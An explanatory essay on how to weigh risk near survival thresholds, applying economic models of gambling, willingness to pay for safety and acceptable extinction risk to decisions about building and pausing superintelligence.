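Some evidence from real decisions is consistent with the model. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners who had lost property took more risk in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses stood just above the water. Farmers in nineteenth-century America and twentieth-century Bangladesh could grow food or a riskier crop for sale. In both places, large farms grew a greater share of the risky crop than medium-sized ones, but the share rose again on the smallest farms. Other disasters, however, have made people more cautious. The model can explain either result, depending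 on how well off people were before the shock, which is often unknown. Du Buisson de Courson acknowledges in a thesis that this makes the theory hard to refute with such studies.

Later assessments have narrowed the model's scope. *Living on the Edge* (2026), by Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people on very low incomes in France. Nettle, one of the model's originators, worked on the study. Most people close to the threshold were careful, and many relied on family, friends or institutions. People cheated, stole or took other risks only in rare cases of severe hardship with no outside help. Du Buisson de Courson concedes that he entirely missed the importance of social support when he built the models, and he now worries about overusing what he calls a toy model. The interviews suggest that people in trouble usually look for a better option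 before they gamble, and that many find one.

### Gambling for resurrection

A bank manager can face a choice that looks similar. Suppose a bank has £90 million and owes £100 million to its depositors, whose money the government insures. If the bank closes today, its owners get nothing and the government pays the missing £10 million. But the manager could put all £90 million into a property deal that has a 20% chance of returning £150 million and otherwise returns £30 million.

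The deal is bad overall because it turns £90 million into £54 million on average. But it is attractive to the owners, who would get nothing today and would have a 20% chance of keeping £50 million if they took it. The government's bill would rise from £10 million to an average of £56 million.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Many American savings and loan associations did it in the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open with insured deposits. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in a 1994 article, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A leader who expects to lose office after any defeat has a reason to continue a losing war, hoping for a sudden reversal, because soldiers and civilians would suffer most of the harm from a worse defeat.

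The failures of the charity with the concert really are equally bad, since the donors get their money back, but the bank's failures are equally bad only for its owners. For the government, a shortfall of £70 million is seven times as bad as one of £10 million. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the decision-maker would still take the gamble if they had to pay for all its losses. The charity would still hold its concert, but the bank's owners would close the bank.

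An AI company close to bankruptcy, or one that rivals are about to overtake, could have the same incentive as the bank. Its threshold is its survival as a business, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage its last model does. But the shareholders would die with everybody else in the worst case, which gives them a reason for care that the bank's owners lack.

### High-variance plans for AI

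Some people who worry about AI think humanity itself is below the threshold. They argue that if ordinary research will almost certainly fail to make superintelligence safe in time, slightly improving that research is pointless, and people should look for high-variance plans, which will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly. Such a plan might be a strange research idea that most experts dismiss, or a campaign that stakes a movement's whole reputation on one treaty.

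People often compare this situation to that of a start-up with three months of cash left. A 5% improvement in its product won't save it, so it would do better to spend everything on an unlikely attempt to win one enormous customer. The comparison correctly shows that small improvements don't help if they fall short of what survival requires, but it makes failure seem routine. When a start-up fails, its investors lose a sum they agreed to risk, and most of them have money in other companies, whereas humanity has no other planet to fall back on.

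Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known statement of this pessimism in a post on 1 April 2022 titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should instead help it die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts equally. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much dignity as raising it from 1% to 2%, although the second change saves ten times as many lives in expectation. The measure is therefore better for keeping despairing people working than for choosing between projects.

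The date led some readers to wonder whether he was joking, but the post contains a serious warning against a tempting form of the high-variance argument. Somebody with a scheme that will work only if alignment is easy may reason that everybody dies otherwise, so they may as well assume that it is easy. Yudkowsky wrote that if this argument justified any convenient assumption, a person could make exactly one, ever. He objected that people rarely stop there, and instead assume away each unwelcome fact they meet. After five assumptions with a probability of 20% each, their plan depends on all five being true, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and they may not have noticed.

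He also thought such people misjudge where survival would come from. If humanity survives, he thought, it will probably be because something unexpectedly goes well and people who stayed realistic about their situation are ready to use it. A plan that relies on one particular piece of luck is useless if a different one comes along. The woman who bets £29 instead of £30 is realistic in this way, because she recognises that she may lose and leaves herself a way to reach £100 if she does.

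Choosing a high-variance plan is easy to confuse with conveniently assuming that the plan will work. The charity that holds a concert knows that the concert has an 84% chance of failing, and chooses it because the letters have a 98% chance of failing. If the charity assumed that the concert would succeed, it might sign a contract to repair a building it will probably lose.

Later that month, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied with a post called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would save a losing player. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the 20 left in her deck, which gives her a 10% chance. She should save whatever she needs to play those cards, even if this would weaken her in a longer game, because she will lose next turn if she can't play one of them.

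Playing to her outs resembles assuming that the right card will come, but it makes sense only if she is right about the other 18 cards. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her opponent is bluffing, in which case she would win the longer game unless she had weakened herself. Playing normally gives her a 20% chance of winning, while playing to her outs gives her at most 10%, from the cases where the threat is real. Unless her preparations also help against a bluff, she should play normally.

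The argument for high-variance plans in AI depends on similar premises: that all failures are equally bad, that there is no better plan, and that ordinary effort really will fall short.

Failures are about equally bad if they all mean extinction, but many plans can fail in ways that leave people alive and worse off, for example by discrediting a field whose help they will need later. If the charity could keep whatever it raised, the concert would be the better choice, despite raising less on average, only if saving the building were worth at least another £74,000. There may also be more than one threshold. Houston and Rosenström describe an animal for which survival is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. A steady food supply guarantees survival, so it is worth 5. A gamble that guarantees survival and gives the animal an even chance of reproducing is worth 6, while an even gamble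 between death and reproduction is worth only 3.5. Similarly, someone who wants AI to cure diseases as well as spare humanity has reason to accept some variance, but not variance that endangers survival.

The assumption that no better plan exists is often the weakest. Dubins and Savage compared ways of betting in one casino and did not consider whether the player could borrow the money instead. If the charity improved its letters so that they brought in £95,000 on average, with the same spread, their chance of success would rise from 2% to 16%, the same as the concert's. Several modest attempts can also have a better chance than one bold one. Eight independent projects with a 2.3% chance each, any one of which would be enough, have a combined chance of about 17%. AI safety projects are unlikely to be fully independent, since they may share a mistaken assumption about how AI works, but there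 should still be a reason for putting everything into a single gamble.

Whether ordinary effort will fall short depends on the forecast, and a small error in it can change which plan is better. Suppose the charity's forecasts for both plans are £10,000 too low. The letters would then have a 50% chance of success and the concert only 31%. If the charity is unsure whether its forecasts are too low, it should choose the concert only if it is at least 58% confident in its original forecasts.

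Most published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%, don't put humanity below the threshold. If results followed a bell curve, a chance of success above one half would mean that the average result was already good enough, and a wider spread would make catastrophe more likely. AI outcomes may well not follow a bell curve, but people who hold these estimates still have to show that a gamble improves the odds, because they can't defend it merely by saying that humanity has nothing to lose.

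For somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, by contrast, more variance improves the odds of survival, but perhaps not by much. If survival is as far off as £200,000 is for the charity, a moderately wider spread of outcomes adds almost nothing, and it is more useful to look for ways to raise the average. Yudkowsky has since campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would give ordinary research more time.

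## How much to give up for safety when disaster is already likely

People can improve their chance of survival by spending money as well as by accepting added danger. A puzzle about Russian roulette suggests that spending a lot, though it may seem wasteful, makes sense when disaster is already likely.

### Four bullets or one

Suppose a kidnapper forces you to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but lets you pay him to remove one bullet first. Removing a bullet lowers your risk of dying by 17 percentage points whether the gun holds four bullets or one. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet, partly because they place extra value on certainty.

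Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational person forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver would pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. With four bullets, three would remain after you paid, so you would still have a 50% chance of dying, and money is less use to you when you are dead. They call this the dead-anyway effect.

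Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give a formula for somebody who has no heirs and whose utility is the square root of her wealth if she lives and zero if she dies. Let p be her chance of survival before she pays and x the amount by which paying raises it. If her wealth is 1, the largest share of it that she would pay, m, leaves her expected utility unchanged:

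(p + x)√(1 − m) = p

Solving for m gives

m = 1 − (p / (p + x))²

Removing the only bullet raises her chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, so she would pay up to 1 − (5/6)², or 31% of her wealth. Removing one of four bullets raises it from 2/6 to 3/6, so she would pay up to 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

| Bullets in the gun | Chance of survival if she doesn't pay | Chance if she pays to remove one | Most she would pay |
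|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 100% | 31% of her wealth |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 36% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 75% |
| 6 | 0 | 17% | everything |

Her limit depends on the proportion by which her chance of survival rises. She would therefore pay the same 56% to remove both bullets from a gun that held two, because this also multiplies her chance of survival by 1.5. Many people find that hard to believe. A commenter in the online discussion *Zeckhauser's roulette* suggests imagining that she pays only if she survives. This doesn't change her limit, because she can't use money when she is dead. Removing one of four bullets gives her half the benefit of removing both of two, but she also pays half as often.

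The survival rule gives a matching result. With four bullets in the gun, she could accept an added risk of up to one third to remove one, and losing 56% of her wealth would cut her utility from living by one third.

Someone forced to play Russian roulette would pay more to remove one bullet when the gun holds more of them, because she is more likely to die and have no use for the money. The effect is weaker if she wants to leave money to heirs. If money mattered as much to her after death as before, she would pay the same to remove one bullet however many the gun held.

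### When the public pays

A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure. In the square-root example, someone with a 10% chance of living would pay nine times as much for a small increase in that chance as an equally rich person with a 90% chance. A government that based its spending on what each person would pay would spend far more on the first, although both people's chances of living would rise by the same amount.

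Pratt and Zeckhauser think this would be a mistake. The patient places little value on the money because they may not live to spend it, but most of the taxpayers who provide it will survive and could have used it. To find a fairer rule, they ask what people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or what risks they would face. If everyone were going to be equally rich, they would want each pound of public money to prevent as many deaths as possible. A government can achieve this by multiplying each person's willingness to pay by the average value of an extra pound to that person, taking into account the chance that they die. This removes the ninefold difference in the example. Pratt and Zeckhauser believe that society currently spends too much on treating people in great danger and too little on prevention.

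There is also an opposite effect when people pay for their own safety, because each payment leaves them poorer and makes the next one harder to afford. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a one-in-ten chance of a single death, but a resident who faced that whole risk alone would be very unlikely to pay that much.

A government has reason to remove the dead-anyway effect from its spending decisions only if some people are in more danger than others. When everyone faces the same danger, as with human extinction, money is also worth less to the taxpayers who fund the spending.

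Annuities change how much people would pay for safety. An annuity is a contract that pays only while the buyer is alive. If three people with a one-in-three chance of survival each put in £100, a fair insurer can pay £300 to the one who lives. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) shows that a person with fair annuities and no heirs will still pay more for safety when the risk is higher, but for a different reason. The higher the risk, the more the annuity pays her if she survives, so she minds losing each pound less. If the woman with the revolver has all her wealth in the annuity, the paper's formulas imply that she would pay half as much for a small improvement in her chances as she would without it. She would still pay two and a half times as much with four bullets in the gun as with one.

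The effect can reverse for a father whose family lives on his salary. If he dies, the salary stops, so his savings may be worth more to his family than they would have been to him. A higher risk of death then makes his savings more valuable, and he will pay less for safety. Breyer and Felder cite a survey in which people usually offered to pay more for safety when the baseline risk was smaller, and a study of households that found no clear sign of the dead-anyway effect. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

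These complications mostly disappear in the case of extinction. Extinction leaves no heirs, and if everybody lives or dies together, an annuity can't pay survivors extra with money from those who died. The heirless woman with a revolver is therefore a better model of extinction than of ordinary illness.

### When another danger remains

Suppose the kidnapper loads one bullet but will also toss a coin after the game and shoot the woman if it lands tails. Removing the bullet now raises her chance of survival from 42% to 50%. This gain is half as large as before, because half the time that removing the bullet saves her in the game, she is shot after the coin toss. If she has no heirs, she should still pay up to 31% of her wealth, since the coin toss also halves the chance that she will be alive to miss the money. If she has heirs, she should pay less, because they will miss the money even if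 she dies.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that under reasonable assumptions a background risk of death lowers what people will pay to reduce another risk. The effect is negligible for small background risks but can be substantial for large ones.

Many philosophers believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the first belief undermines the second. In his simplest model, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, q. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if it is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

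Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Survival is worth five centuries on average, this one and the equivalent of four more, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving a risk of 2% adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so this reduction is also worth half a century. Removing any fraction of this century's risk is worth the same fraction of a century, whatever the initial risk.

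If the two actions instead removed one percentage point of risk each, pessimism would lower their value. Each reduction would be worth a twentieth of the present century at a baseline risk of 20%, and half of it at 2%. The contrast is greater if future centuries are better than this one. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century at a baseline of 20%, but 50 times the present century at 0.2%.

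Most of the value of survival in the model comes from future centuries, each of which is assumed to be as dangerous as this one. Someone who cares only about people alive today would reach a different conclusion, because halving a 20% risk saves ten times as many of them on average as halving a 2% risk.

### The time of perils

People who think the risk is high often reply that it will fall over time. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

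Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should mostly try to enjoy the time they have.

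His figures for humanity follow the same pattern. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now and will later fall to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, about eight if it lasts for five, and less than half a century if it lasts for twenty. If the danger ends after this century, the same cut is worth about 20 centuries, but it would be worth only two if this century's risk were 2%. When the danger ends that soon, pessimism about the present makes action more valuable, as most people would expect.

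Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they say little about how wisdom would make it so much safer. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that rich societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. But Aschenbrenner's model assumes that risk comes from consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

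Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage all other risks. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission, saying that the idea of a godlike, well-behaved AI needs a long discussion of its own.

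The omission limits what we can learn from the paper about AI. Some people expect one dangerous transition, after which machines protect humanity from everything else. If the period of danger is that short, a high baseline risk makes safety work more valuable. But these people also have to explain why the risk would then stay near 0.1% a century for hundreds of centuries, which is much harder than showing that AI is dangerous now.

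### Jones's estimate for AI

The benefit to people alive today can be enough to justify spending on AI safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives future generations no weight in its main calculation. United States agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000.

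In an earlier model, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In a newer one, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of their income people should spend on making it safer. They spend for ten years and then face a one-time extinction risk, which would be 1% without the spending. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and the first dollars reduce it the most. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

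The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

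The full model recommends much more than that:

| Assumptions | Best spending each year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |

Doubling the risk raises the best spending by only about half, because each further dollar achieves less.

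Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across all runs. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). Spending nothing was best in 33% of the runs, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective measures. When Jones allowed the initial risk to be as high as 10%, spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 86.5% of the runs.

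These results depend on the high value of life and on how well spending reduces the risk. If spending were only a fifth as effective as Jones first assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero. The 65% is a share of simulations, so it depends on the ranges Jones chose. Agencies have long experience of valuing lives, but nobody has comparable data on how much extinction risk a billion dollars can remove.

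*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds a large willingness to pay for safety. Even when p(doom) is near the low end of AI experts' estimates, the paper's ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk. Growiec and Prettner point out that the world spends almost nothing on AI safety by comparison. But the 10% is the value of eliminating the risk with certainty, and since safety research may fail, it is not a sensible research budget.

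### Which way a higher baseline pushes

In Jones's model, a higher baseline risk raises optimal spending because there is more risk to remove. As with the survival rule, only the risk that spending can remove matters. If spending could remove at most a hundredth of a 50% risk, the optimal amount would be 15.8% of GDP, the same as when it can remove up to half of a 1% risk.

Danger from other sources, by contrast, reduces how much is worth giving up for AI safety, as in Thorstad's argument, because people saved from AI may die of something else. Jones would account for such dangers by giving less weight to the future. If there were a separate 20% chance that a pandemic kills everyone by the end of the decade, surviving the AI danger would be worth a fifth less.

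The dead-anyway effect makes people spend more on safety when they could otherwise use the money only after the danger has passed. It is absent from Jones's model because people there give up consumption they would have enjoyed before the danger arrives. A man who sees a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone before he retires should put his chance of needing his pension at no more than 50%. He can therefore give up some of his pension savings for safety more readily than this year's holiday.

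## Accepting a chance of extinction in return for benefits

The survival rule allows extra danger only in exchange for a better chance of survival. But people who defend building AI also expect it to cure diseases, create wealth and answer scientific questions. Such benefits could justify some risk even if humanity were otherwise perfectly safe. The existential risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which someone still judges an AI technology worth developing.

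Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this cutoff his Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge.

He favoured continuing to build AI, with extreme caution, partly because he thought humanity was in danger anyway. Even without counting AI, he thought an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much more than 2% likely, because of nuclear war, climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He also gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

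The 2% risk that Aaronson would accept is separate from the 2% risk that he expected. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had reached his estimate by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might. Because the two numbers are the same, the risk he expected from AI was at the limit of what he would accept.

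If the other dangers add up to 10% over the century, the survival rule permits an added risk of 2% as long as AI removes at least 18% of them. But the other dangers may be much smaller. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner estimate that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years on average, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. An expected 10,000 years means a risk of about 1% a century, and even removing all of it would not justify an added 2%. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Aaronson imagines a catastrophe that leaves some survivors, while Growiec and Prettner count extinctions.

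If better odds of survival don't justify the risk, the other benefits have to. Let V₀ be the value of the future without AI and V₁ its value if AI succeeds, and count extinction as zero. Building AI at a risk of x is worthwhile if (1 − x)V₁ is greater than V₀, so

cutoff = 1 − V₀ / V₁

The cutoff is 50% if success would double the value of the future, and a little under 5% if it would add only 5%. The calculations that follow differ mainly in their definition of value.

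### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which preceded Jones's work on safety spending, weighs the danger of extinction against economic growth. In its hypothetical scenario, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1%.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Since AI adds 10% to consumption, people should use it. But as they grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further purchases. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the 1% risk is as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which cancels the gain from AI, so they should switch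 it off.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Jones's formulas give these two utility curves, with average American consumption today set at 1:

- γ = 1: utility = 6 + ln(consumption)
- γ = 2: utility = 7 − 1 / consumption

Utility today is 6 whether γ is 1 or 2. If γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility can grow without limit, but if γ = 2, it can never exceed 7.

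On the unlimited curve, people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would become 55 times as high, and the accumulated risk of extinction would be one in three. The gamble is worthwhile because it raises utility from 6 to 10 if people survive, and a two-thirds chance of 10 is worth 6.7. On the curve with a ceiling, the same gamble offers a two-thirds chance of slightly less than 7, worth only 4.7. People should instead stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

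On both curves, a risk of 2% a year costs 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1% a year, accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction overall is justified. Jones thinks that either figure could be right.

The cutoff also depends on how rich people are. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years' consumption to someone who lives on half the American average. That person should accept up to a 4% chance of extinction a year for the same growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than about 0.8%.

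In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The cutoffs are as follows:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
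| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk of extinction. Infinite wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, and once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. Doubling the length of life justifies much more risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

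Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones discounts later years less, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because a lower death rate benefits every later generation. The second result compares adopting AI now with never having the longer lives. If people could get the same medicine a few decades later at less risk, concern for the distant future would be a reason to wait.

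### When it is better not to build

Growiec and Prettner find much lower cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume γ = 2, 30% annual growth with AI, and a 3% discount rate. Under these assumptions, an ideal planner should build AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner should build it only if humanity would last at least another 379 years. With a 30% risk of immediate extinction and a further 30% risk later, the later disaster would have to be at least 1,785 years away.

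They also consider a danger that keeps increasing as people become richer, and conclude that the planner should never build such an AI. "Never" is too strong, because the benefits of faster economic growth would outweigh a danger that increased slowly enough.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoff of one in 100,000 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 7%, although both assume that γ is 2. Most of the difference comes from how close each model places people to the maximum possible utility. In Jones's model, average American consumption is seven times the level at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so people already have nearly all the utility they could ever have. A year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With seven in place of 47,000,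 Growiec and Prettner's formula gives a cutoff of about 8%.

The lower figure is therefore weak evidence against building AI. But for anyone who accepts a ceiling on utility and puts the risk at 10% or more, as Hinton does, growth alone still does not justify building AI, and the case for taking the risk has to rest on longer lives.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting some chance of extinction in return for the benefits of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

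Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has only a small chance of dying on any one day, but the risk accumulates. An operation carries a much greater immediate risk but offers many healthy years if it succeeds.

His simplest calculation starts with how long people would live without superintelligence. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. This is a reasonable estimate if medicine improves slowly.

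The next premise is much more speculative. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that shared human aims would find ways to reverse ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007). He calls this estimate conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

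He also assumes that failure would kill everybody immediately, and he adopts a person-affecting view, meaning that he counts only the interests of people who exist now. Launching superintelligence at a risk of x then raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. It doesn't depend much on the exact lifespan, because a lifespan of 400 years would still give 90%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cutoff would be 67%.

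When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied online that the simple model was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it gives a person's thousandth year of life the same weight as their next year.

Most people probably don't value years that way. As Bostrom points out, few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the cutoff would fall to 83%. With the milder curve he takes from health economics, it would fall only to about 93%.

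Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life has much less reason to take the risk. Bostrom suspects people hold this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

### The option of waiting

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A heart patient may also be able to wait for a better surgeon, and Bostrom devotes most of his paper to the equivalent option of delaying the launch.

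Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining extinction risk each year, while 2.5% of people die each year of ordinary causes (which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life). If the risk is now 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting loses only about 1.25 points and is the better choice. If the risk is now 10%, waiting a year gains one point and loses about 2.25, so launching now is better.

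Bostrom gives a formula for the best launch date, from which the risk at that date follows. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and s the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 if it removes 10% a year). People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

With his figures for m₀ and m₁, this gives:

| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Highest risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk is now 50% | Best wait if the risk is now 90% |
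|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 5 years |

The 97% cutoff, the risk above which people should refuse to launch, therefore applies only if they expect no progress in safety. If research removes even a tenth of the danger each year, the cutoff falls to 19%. Fast progress makes the wait short because the danger soon becomes small. Waiting can be pointless if progress is very slow, since people would die in the meantime for almost no gain in safety.

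In later versions of the model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build the system and the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help them. He therefore advises moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years. This works only if researchers can study the finished system without losing control of it, and if rival developers leave them time to do so.

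Medical progress would also change the advice. In one variation, Bostrom supposes that people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Fewer of them would then die during a 50-year delay than would die during a ten-year delay today. He doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is. His argument for haste depends on superintelligence being by far the quickest way to longer lives.

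Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by driving research into secret military projects or by turning into a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Future generations and other people's wishes

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström expresses shock at Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom had argued for years that the greatest loss from extinction would be all the people who would never live. Bostrom says openly that the paper leaves them out and that he may consider them in later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion while denying responsibility for it.

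Bostrom responded to similar criticism online by saying that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct as a complete theory. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and he finds it useful to work out each part separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

It is legitimate to consider people alive today separately, but leaving out future people can change the answer completely. Suppose that for each person alive today, 100 people will live later, for 70 years each, unless humanity goes extinct. Adding their 7,000 years to both sides of Bostrom's comparison makes the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk 1 − 7,040/8,400, or 16%. With a million future people for each person alive today, the cutoff is about one in 50,000. Häggström quotes a conservative estimate by Bostrom himself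 that implies slightly more than a million.

These figures assume that later generations would live equally long whether or not people launch superintelligence now. If later generations could also live for 1,400 years, but only if people launched it now, the cutoff with 100 later people would return to about 95%. But they could also benefit from a later, safer launch. Many people alive today would die during a 30-year delay, but somebody born in 200 years would lose almost nothing unless another disaster destroyed humanity during that time.

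One reader of Bostrom's paper proposed a different bargain, in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Under the simple model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the bargain monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the bargain would produce extreme inequality, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress. That distinction is a weak defence for someone who decides to launch a system they expect to kill everyone.

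Jones acknowledges the same problem with his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as no better than a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

People alive today also care about more than how long they live. Häggström suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most to reject even 1%, though he cites no survey. Anyone who rejected 1% would either think a thousand years is hardly better than an ordinary lifetime, or care about something that Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

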